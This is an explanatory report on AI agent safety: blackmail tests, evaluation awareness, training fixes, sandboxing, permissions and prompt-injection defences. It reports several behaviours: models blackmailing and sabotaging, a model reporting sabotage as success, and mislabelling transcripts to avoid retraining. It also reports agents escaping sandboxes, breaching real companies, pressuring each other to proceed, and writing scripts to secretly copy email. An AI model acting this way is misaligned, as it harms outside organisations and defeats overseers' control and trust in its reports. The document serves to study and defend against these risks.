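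Results from 2026 are mixed. Lynch and colleagues had models work on a fictional research project that the models had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it suspected a test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. There were too few runs to show whether suspicion made any difference.

How often models mention being tested is also becoming a less reliable measure of whether they recognize a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that this model can often distinguish a test from real use even when it doesn't say so. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness in the later model, and that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

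Artificial scenarios may still be informative. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends them on the view that a language model simulates characters, and that assistant training makes it simulate one particular character consistently. A strange situation then shows how that character behaves under pressure. If a few emails about an affair can turn a helpful assistant into a blackmailer, the developer has learned that the character is fragile, whether or not the model recognized that the situation was artificial.

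### Evidence that does not depend on the model's account

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". Adding a pattern to the model's activity, a technique called steering, let them test whether it affected behaviour.

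IT Brief Australia reports that an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs in a scenario much like the one with Kyle. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. The "desperate" pattern first appeared while the model was reading desperate emails from other characters. It later came to represent the model's own situation as the model worked out its response.

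This finding is the best evidence for imitation. The model learned the patterns from human writing. The patterns respond to the tone of the surrounding text and change what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. The finding also does not rule out goal pursuit, because a desperate person still pursues a goal, but with fewer scruples.

Another way to test for motive is to reverse the consequences of an action. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct answer was always "non-compliant". When the prompt added that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said instead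 that the "compliant" label would have that effect, the error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%.

Confusion about the question would not produce that difference, which is visible without reading the model's reasoning. The label depended on what it would cause. The result is limited, though, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other developers showed a much smaller effect. A wrong label is not a threat, but the same method would work for blackmail. An experimenter could keep the affair, the deadline and the frantic tone, and add an email showing that any threat to Kyle would bring the shutdown forward. A motive would be the better explanation if the threats stopped, and the plot would be if they continued.

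### Training the disposition

By May 2026, Anthropic researchers had considered three possible causes of the blackmail by the Claude 4 models (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The training meant to make the models harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training such as coding might have had a bad side effect, or the harmlessness training might have left gaps. They largely favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. When one of these models acted alone with an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

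This explanation adds a cause to the story explanation, and some of the evidence supports it well. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had any name other than Claude, as if the safety training were partly tied to the name. (The agent in the 2025 experiment was called Alex.) Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though none of the stories dealt with blackmail.

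The evidence against the other causes is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, so the harmlessness training is unlikely to have taught blackmail. But they used only practice tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about the side effects of training on coding and other tasks.

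They then compared ways of training the behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misconduct in three test scenarios covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The rate started at 22%.

- The obvious remedy was to train on near-copies of the tests. About 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%.
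- Examples that also explained the refusal did much better. To produce them, the researchers temporarily instructed a model to value things like honesty and human decision-making, and removed the instruction before training on its answers. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much material.
- The most efficient material contained no temptation for the AI at all. A user described an ethical dilemma of his own, and the assistant gave considered advice. This matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

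The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the values Claude should have. Without that revision, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

A developer can therefore use training material that never mentions threats to make a model threaten people less often, though an employer who buys the model cannot easily check whether this worked. Kutasov and colleagues describe such training as only part of a solution. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests, but they say this does not guarantee safety in every situation.

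### Results from newer models

Researchers can now learn less from the original blackmail test than they once could. In June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with four models, running each combination three times for 48 responses in total. The models clearly refused to leak the documents. In the blackmail scenario, the length limit cut off some responses, but even those were heading toward a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, because the published ones have been available since 2025 and newer models may have learned from them. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models originally trained before the scenarios were published.

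Developers have moved towards broader tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists no separate blackmail test. It reports the company's best scores so far on an automated audit, in which AI systems probe the model's behaviour across many situations. Monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic found that it tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses covered. According to the card, it was trying to complete the user's task in these cases rather than pursue a goal of its own. A broad audit is harder to train for than one well-known scenario, but it doesn't give a blackmail rate to compare with the 96% for Claude Opus 4.

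### Threats as a warning sign

There is a case for letting a confined model make threats it can't carry out. A threat is easy to notice, and it gives developers a reason to investigate before anyone gives the model more access. For example, Anthropic found blackmail behavior while auditing the Claude 4 models, which, along with other findings, led it to revise its safety training.

Training a model not to make threats may remove evidence of the underlying disposition without removing the disposition itself. In the invented example from earlier, an observer starts with a 5% estimate that a model has the disposition. The observer knows that models with it threaten people in 80% of suitable tests, and models without it do so in 2%. A test without a threat therefore lowers the estimate to about 1%. But if training has taught both kinds of model not to make threats in that test, the absence of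 a threat is equally likely either way, and the estimate stays at 5%.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. In the emotion research, as The Decoder describes it, steering the model towards "desperate" also made it cheat more on tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. So a developer who trains a model only to sound calm cannot assume that it has stopped cheating.

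One counterargument is that some training changes the disposition too. The advice about users' dilemmas was very different from the blackmail test, so the model could not have passed by memorising the right response to an affair and a deadline. The model also did best overall on a separate, broader assessment of misconduct. In other experiments, the gains from training on the constitution persisted through further reinforcement learning. If the disposition has become rarer, the observer's 5% estimate was too high, and losing the threats does little harm.

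This evidence supports the warning for the obvious kind of training and the reply for some other kinds. A developer can tell which kind it has used only by testing the model on situations kept out of training, which is why Kutasov and colleagues valued the blackmail scenario as a held-out test. Such tests give limited assurance, because they cover a finite set of situations and a model may recognise them as tests.

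Developers and deployers can preserve threats as a sign of intent without letting them reach customers or staff, who may be frightened even by an empty threat. A developer can collect threats in simulations with fictional recipients, and a deployer can log threats and block them before delivery. Neither should treat the absence of threats as proof of safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the research project without warning and reported the run as a routine success.

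A deployer can take precautions without determining what the model intends. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that American government definitions of insider risk cover people who use their authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and they propose treating AI models in sensitive posts the same way. In 2025, Anthropic also recommended precautions that don't depend on the model's motive: requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and considering carefully whether an agent can read more than the people it deals with need to know.

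## Sandboxing the system

A sandbox confines the programs an agent runs, and it works the same way whether the model wrote a harmful command to pursue a goal or to imitate a story. The techniques come mostly from operating systems, which have long had to stop one program from damaging another. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the software that runs the model's tools to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and devices.

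### What happens when an agent runs a command

Suppose the office assistant has to add up a year of invoices. The model writes a short program and a tool call to run it. The model usually stays on its developer's servers, and only the program runs inside the sandbox.

The software outside the model starts the program as a separate process with its own area of memory. The restrictions have to be in force before the program runs its first instruction. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents in which the new process waits until a trusted supervisor program has attached to it from outside. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and the supervisor decides cases that depend on what the program does as it runs.

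Some of the rules cover files. The company might let the program read the invoices and write to a scratch folder, but block its access to everything else on the computer. Sandlock can also capture the program's changes in a separate copy, which the company then merges into the real folder or discards. If the program deleted every invoice, the originals would remain until somebody accepted the change.

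Other rules cover the network. The program can open a connection only through the kernel, and the sandbox checks the destination against a list of approved addresses. Adding up invoices needs no connection, so here the list can be empty. When the list isn't empty, the check is fairly coarse, because a stranger may be able to receive data at the same address the company uses for its own work. Sandlock can also check which page or function the program requests at that address, but the company has to set it up to read encrypted traffic.

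The sandbox also caps memory and the number of processes so that a faulty program doesn't stall the whole computer. When the program ends, its output goes back to the model as text. If the sandbox is a disposable machine, the company deletes it and starts the next task from a clean copy. This removes any files the agent left for a later session, but it doesn't reverse a payment the bank has already made.

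### What the two sides still share

A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine. Disconnected hardware is a separate computer with no network link.

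| Boundary | What inside and outside still share | Speed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process, such as Sandlock | The host's kernel | About 6 milliseconds to start | Quick work on local files, with approved connections |
| Container, such as Docker | The host's kernel and the container software | About 300 milliseconds to start | Most programming and office tasks |
| Virtual machine, such as the lightweight Firecracker | The physical computer and the hypervisor | About 100 milliseconds to start; full-sized machines take longer | Almost any software, at the price of more preparation |
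| Disconnected hardware | People, and whatever they carry in and out | Someone moves every file by hand | Self-contained work; no mail, payments or online lookups |

The starting times come from Wang and Zheng, who built one of the tools they compare. The delays matter because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 40 a minute, starting a new container for each command would take 12 seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take about a quarter of a second. Stronger separation is not always slower, since the virtual machine in their comparison starts faster than the container. But Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws, so their figures are not evidence that a restricted process would contain a highly skilled attacker.

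Disconnecting the system reduces its usefulness the most. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so a company that wants a disconnected assistant has to choose a model it can install itself. Even the strict rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allow one external connection by default, to the service that runs the model.

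### The safety argument

The argument that a sandboxed system can do no harm has four premises:

1. Every harmful effect passes through the boundary.
2. The people responsible have configured the boundary as they intended.
3. The boundary is stronger than the system's ability to breach it.
4. What people read from inside does no harm.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, whatever the system intends.

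### Harm that never crosses the boundary

The assistant can do harm without crossing the sandbox's boundary, depending on what the company puts inside. If it works on the real finance folder, it can delete that folder, which the company can avoid by supplying a copy. Passwords need the same care, which is why Anthropic asks its testers to keep the access keys for the model's service outside the test environment. A sandbox also can't keep the payroll running if the assistant stops.

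Output from the sandbox can still cause harm after somebody approves it and takes it out. The assistant might write a spreadsheet macro that an employee copies to her own computer and runs with all her permissions. The sandbox worked as designed, but the macro now runs outside it. A company can reduce this risk considerably with little effort by deciding what goes into the sandbox and checking what people take out.

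### Boundaries set up wrongly

In 2026 two developers found that a boundary they relied on had been open. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The sandbox was meant to keep these attacks inside the simulation. In exercises supplied by an outside company, Irregular, a misconfiguration left the model with internet access, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had none.

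Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six and reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's working data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

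Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An office with a single assistant might accept that rate, but a developer that tests its models hundreds of thousands of times should expect several breaches. The figure does not measure how often a model attacks through an open boundary, because the boundary may have been closed in many of the runs.

The search had also missed a fourth breach, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

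Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Its later analysis concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that let them continue the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first that they were in a simulation, which was true, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. Still, a company would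 be unwise to leave a gap in the boundary and trust the model to stay inside.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now expects outside testers to seal sandboxes by default and to verify the seal before every evaluation. It also expects them to have the model try to escape under close supervision beforehand, and to confirm that the exercise has a solution. Inside the company, a classifier (a program that sorts the model's actions into acceptable and suspect) blocks an apparent escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. While making these changes, Anthropic found further misconfigurations that its models had used, though none had led to a breach outside the sandbox.

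Meta's case came to light on 5 August. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an outside organisation during a capture-the-flag test. The sandbox failed to block internet access as intended. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the model also changed the organisation's internal systems. The News reported that Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has fixed the faults, taken steps to notify those affected and added safeguards. The senator's office wants more information from Meta, including how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

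Anthropic and Meta trained their models separately but used the same supplier, so the supplier's weaknesses exposed both companies. Companies that rent sandboxes from the same supplier should not assume that those sandboxes will fail independently.

Ordinary users are likely to make more mistakes than specialists. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents that people run on their own computers, and several of the protections failed even against modestly skilled attackers. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could also bypass the file controls. One of the four, NemoClaw, runs an existing agent inside a secure environment, which is roughly what an office would buy. Pirch and colleagues conclude that running such agents safely requires detailed knowledge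 of the system and careful configuration.

### Boundaries the system can break

Careful configuration did not prevent a sandbox escape at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which the sandboxes were supposed to keep agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. Although OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, the agents got out through previously unknown security flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

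Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also entered an application on another cloud platform and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

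The number of attempts helps to explain how a validated boundary can fail. If each attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, were one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's agents also did not work independently. They found ways to leave messages for each other, so one agent's discovery became available to the rest.

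The test itself caused some of the persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not finish a task kept trying other routes, some of which led out of the sandbox. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding the model for reporting them, should reduce attempts to leave the sandbox, even without strengthening its boundary.

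In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. An office would normally use a product with such safeguards, so the July breach probably overstates the danger there. Whether a sandbox holds therefore depends on how often the model tries to break out as well as on how strong the sandbox is.

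Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking the company's in-house sandbox to reach outside resources. However, a search of this kind can miss things, as Anthropic's first review did.

A company also has to compare the strength of the sandbox with the abilities of the system again for each new model, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a more skilful one, even if its configuration hasn't changed. The company can restore the safety margin by hardening the sandbox or using a weaker model.

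OpenAI has mostly done the former. It is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that a single compromised component no longer gives access to the internet. It is also investing in using its models to run automated attacks on its own boundaries. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also paused some training while it made these changes.

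### What comes out as text

A system is useless if nobody reads its output, so even a perfect sandbox lets text out. If the office assistant ran on a disconnected computer, the manager could still read a threat against her on the screen. The premise that reading is harmless is therefore false for any threat, even an empty one, that needs only a reader to have an effect.

Text from inside the sandbox can also mislead the software that monitors its boundary. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the July incidents. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

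Other agents may also read what a sandboxed system writes. During the Hugging Face breach, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems and wrote that the task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The message was an instruction with time pressure rather than a threat, but the second agent needed only a place to write it. A company that runs several agents would have to keep them from reading each other's messages, or teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, as OpenAI is now trying to do.

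### Working with a leaky boundary

Most work requires some connection to outside systems. A sealed assistant can add up invoices but cannot pay them or answer a supplier, and each connection the company opens for this work also gives the assistant a way to do harm. The agents in the British government test described earlier never left their sandbox and did not need to, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI's sandbox permitted one connection, to an internal service for installing software, and the isolation failed at that connection.

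An AI system can do some kinds of harm with only an open mail connection. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them or sent an email. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training its models to resist hidden instructions. If the office assistant ran scripts like these, the copies would leave by the same route as its ordinary mail, and the sandbox could distinguish them only with a rule about recipients.

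Wang and Zheng suggest splitting a task into stages with different sandboxes. One stage might have no network connection and read the manager's mail, and another might write to suppliers without seeing that mail. The stages can exchange information only through a link the company has set up. This keeps the assistant useful and closes off one route for blackmail, though somebody still has to decide what may pass along the link.

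A boundary that leaks can still limit the damage. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customers' data, so the gap in one sandbox did not expose them. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at a security firm, argues that instructions to a model cannot make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure around it. This fits Anthropic's case well, since its instructions described a boundary that did not exist. But OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that, where a boundary does exist, instructions and surrounding software can reduce reliance on it.

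A sandbox also produces records, which let Anthropic find breaches months after they happened. But nobody had read the records in time to stop those breaches. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

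In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the messages mattered. The tests resumed, and the breach began within a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

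A day would be enough time to stop an agent that is still probing its sandbox, but not an assistant that already has permission to delete the finance folder and does so in a second. The company needs a way to block commands like that before they run. An office that buys a sandbox should also ask who will receive its alerts and whether that person can switch the agent off.

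## Limiting permissions

The assistant can't delete the finance folder if it has no permission to delete files there. Permissions limit what the assistant can do in the systems the company has connected to it, such as the mail server and the payment service, while a sandbox limits what its programs can touch on a machine. An office assistant does its useful work in those connected systems and could also do most of its harm there.

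### Least privilege

The main principle for setting permissions, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate if somebody misuses a privilege. Neither benefit depends on knowing a program's intent, so the principle applies equally well to a model whose intent is unclear.

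Two of their other principles matter for agents. One is to refuse access unless a rule allows it. If the company lists what the assistant may do and forgets something, its staff will complain the same day, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until it causes damage. The other is to check every access, even when an earlier check approved the same request, because the rules may have changed since.

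A system can record permissions as a list kept with each file of who may use it, or as an unforgeable token that grants access to whoever presents it. Security engineers call the token a "capability", a different sense of the word from a model's knowledge and skill.

### Enforcing it on an agent

The simplest way to connect the assistant would be to let it log in as the manager. The mail server would then give it all her permissions and record its actions as hers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises against this kind of arrangement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent that answers for it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

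Giving the assistant a separate identity does not determine whose requests it should obey. If it is allowed to read the manager's mail, it might summarize that mail for a clerk who asks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts and no restrictions on their tools. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. The company can keep the assistant from sharing the manager's mail with the clerk by having the mail server check the clerk's access rights as well as the assistant's.

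OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to tie an agent's access to a single task. When a person starts the task, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task covers. Software then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The credential stays out of the text the model reads, so the model can't repeat it in a message.

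Suppose the assistant requests a payment of $1,800 to a paper supplier. Ordinary code at the payment service checks that the credential is still valid, that the supplier is on the company's list, that the amount matches an approved invoice, and that the month's total stays under a ceiling. If any check fails, the code refuses the payment and logs the attempt. OpenAI advises companies to put such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that they still apply if an agent finds another route to the payment service.

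Written instructions are much weaker than limits on permissions, as Anthropic found when it forbade blackmail in its 2025 experiment. IMDA likewise recommends blocking a tool, or giving the agent read-only access, rather than asking the agent not to misuse it.

One of IMDA's case studies applies this to payroll. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, the human resources director issues a new authorisation to the payroll agent each month. The authorisation specifies which employees' records the agent may use and caps expense claims and the combined bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside protected hardware and the agent sees only reference codes, so it can't threaten to reveal anyone's salary. The case study is the company's own account and includes no test results.

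### Access that expires

Agents often keep access to files long after they need it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws such access from programming agents. In one example, the agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When the work requires a second file, the agent requests access, and PORTICO grants it only if a rule written in advance covers the request, whatever reason the agent gives. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

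For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. It allowed all ten attempts to reuse old access, while PORTICO rejected all ten. The two versions completed the tasks equally well. The ten constructed attempts are enough to show that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often an agent in an office would try to use old access.

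A model may still have information it read before its access was withdrawn. For example, the contents of the manager's letters may remain in the assistant's input or notes after it loses access to the mailbox. To remove this information, the company would also have to end the session and clear the notes. It would be safer never to show the assistant the letters.

### What the office assistant can still do

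The threats the assistant can carry out depend on what it can read and do. In the grid below, each row adds one kind of action to a chat with the manager, and the cells list the harm that becomes possible.

| Action allowed | It reads only invoices and the supplier list | It also reads the manager's private mail |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the manager only | Frighten her | Frighten her with true details |
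| Mail to colleagues | Accuse her falsely to colleagues | Also show them her letters |
| Mail to people outside | Accuse her falsely to suppliers, the press or her family; reveal prices | Also send them her letters |
| Payments to known suppliers, up to a monthly ceiling | Waste money up to the ceiling | Also put a line from a letter in a payment's reference field |
| Payments to anyone, without a ceiling | Empty the account | Also put a line from a letter in a payment's reference field |
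| Deleting files in the finance folder | Delete the folder | Delete the folder |

Suppose the assistant has all of these permissions and the company stops it from emailing people outside the company. The assistant can no longer write to the press, but it can still send the letters to every colleague. In Anthropic's experiment, this restriction would have blocked the message to the executive's wife, if she used an outside address, but not the one to the whole staff.

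If the assistant still needs internal mail, the company can let it write only to the clerk who handles invoices. The assistant could still send the clerk the letters or a false accusation. To prevent that, the company could replace free text with a form that offers a few fixed messages, such as "purchase order missing" or "amount does not match". IMDA similarly suggests structured messages between agents because they leave less room for unintended instructions. With only fixed messages, however, the assistant can't explain an unusual problem to the clerk.

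A cap on payments reduces the possible loss but doesn't make the threat empty. The cap also has to apply to the total, because with a limit of only $2,000 per payment, an assistant that makes 40 payments a day could still spend $80,000 a day. A fixed list of payees keeps the money from going to a stranger, and a known supplier will probably return an overpayment. The payment software should fill in the reference field from the invoice number, because otherwise the assistant can use even a one-dollar payment to send a message.

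Hiding the private mail removes the threats that depend on its contents, but not false accusations, which need no secret. The secret may also appear elsewhere, such as in a hotel bill among the expense claims, so the company has to consider what the remaining documents reveal.

With all four restrictions in place, and no right to delete files, the assistant could still waste money up to the ceiling, stop working or frighten the manager. It could still match and pay routine invoices, but it could no longer answer a supplier who asked why a payment was late.

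### When permitted actions add up to harm

A company can approve each of an agent's permissions separately and still get a result it would have forbidden. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a subscription for signing documents is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the sum is under the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract that nobody authorised. An agent can do this without bad intent if it interprets its task broadly.

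Steps that are each legitimate can also combine to leak information. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may read internal data, summarise it and write a report, which together can carry sensitive information out of the company. They argue that a sandbox alone can't prevent this, and propose an operating system in which an agent must declare its inputs, outputs and connections before it starts. The system creates only the declared connections, labels data by its source, and blocks or edits output that the labels don't allow. The proposal relies on someone trustworthy to write good declarations.

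A broad permission can undermine narrower restrictions. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email but had unrestricted access to the command line. It used that access to disable its entire email program, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Removing the delete tool from an assistant that still has the command line achieves little, and may lead it to do something cruder.

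Checking every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and the harm may depend on the order the agent uses them in. Designers have therefore looked for general rules about which permissions an agent should not have together.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of this kind. It addresses prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can detect such instructions reliably, Meta advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

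- A: it processes input from untrusted sources;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The office assistant has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' mail, can see the manager's letters and sends messages. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the assistant to forward the letters. The company can stop this by removing any one property. It could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any message to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

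An agent that can open web pages can also send information out, which is easy to overlook. It can add private text to the address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then read it. For a travel assistant with access to private data, Meta therefore suggests allowing only addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent put together itself.

Meta reports no measurements of how many attacks the rule stops or how much work it prevents, but its examples show how the rule restricts agents. The travel assistant must ask before each booking, a research assistant has to browse without the user's logged-in accounts, and a programming agent with access to internal systems can read only material from approved authors. An agent may change its combination of permissions during a session. For instance, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal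 files.

The rule is less useful against a model that makes threats without an outsider's help. An assistant that reads only trusted internal mail, knows private facts and can send messages has properties B and C, which the rule allows and which the assistant needs for blackmail. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, involved no outside attacker. To ensure that the assistant cannot carry out a threat to expose the letters, the company has to separate private data from outgoing messages even when every input is trustworthy. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it covers agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

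### Tracking where data may go

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties by controlling how data moves between them. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models so that the one that reads untrusted text can't act.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the paper supplier sent today. A planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but not the mail. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and pay it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls. A hidden instruction in the invoice to mail out the finance folder can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

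A dishonest supplier could still change a value in the plan, such as the account number. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software running the program therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a small function examines the call and these records, then allows or refuses the call. The company could write a function that refuses any account number taken from an email and accepts only those on its supplier list.

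This arrangement could also make some blackmail harder. The planning model can act but does not read the letters, and the model that reads them can't send anything. If a letter is marked as readable only by the manager, the software can refuse to send it to a colleague, whatever the reason for the request. But the second model could still write a threat into a summary that the manager reads. These conclusions are inferred from the design, because the published tests cover planted instructions and not threats by the model itself.

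CaMeL has worked well against planted instructions in tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended those tasks to groups of agents and tested five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL.

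Even without CaMeL, the agents resisted about 87% of the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the functions that check data before each tool call, because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. The drop to 0.2% therefore comes from separating planning from reading. The tests didn't measure how much protection the data rules would add, or how much legitimate work they would block.

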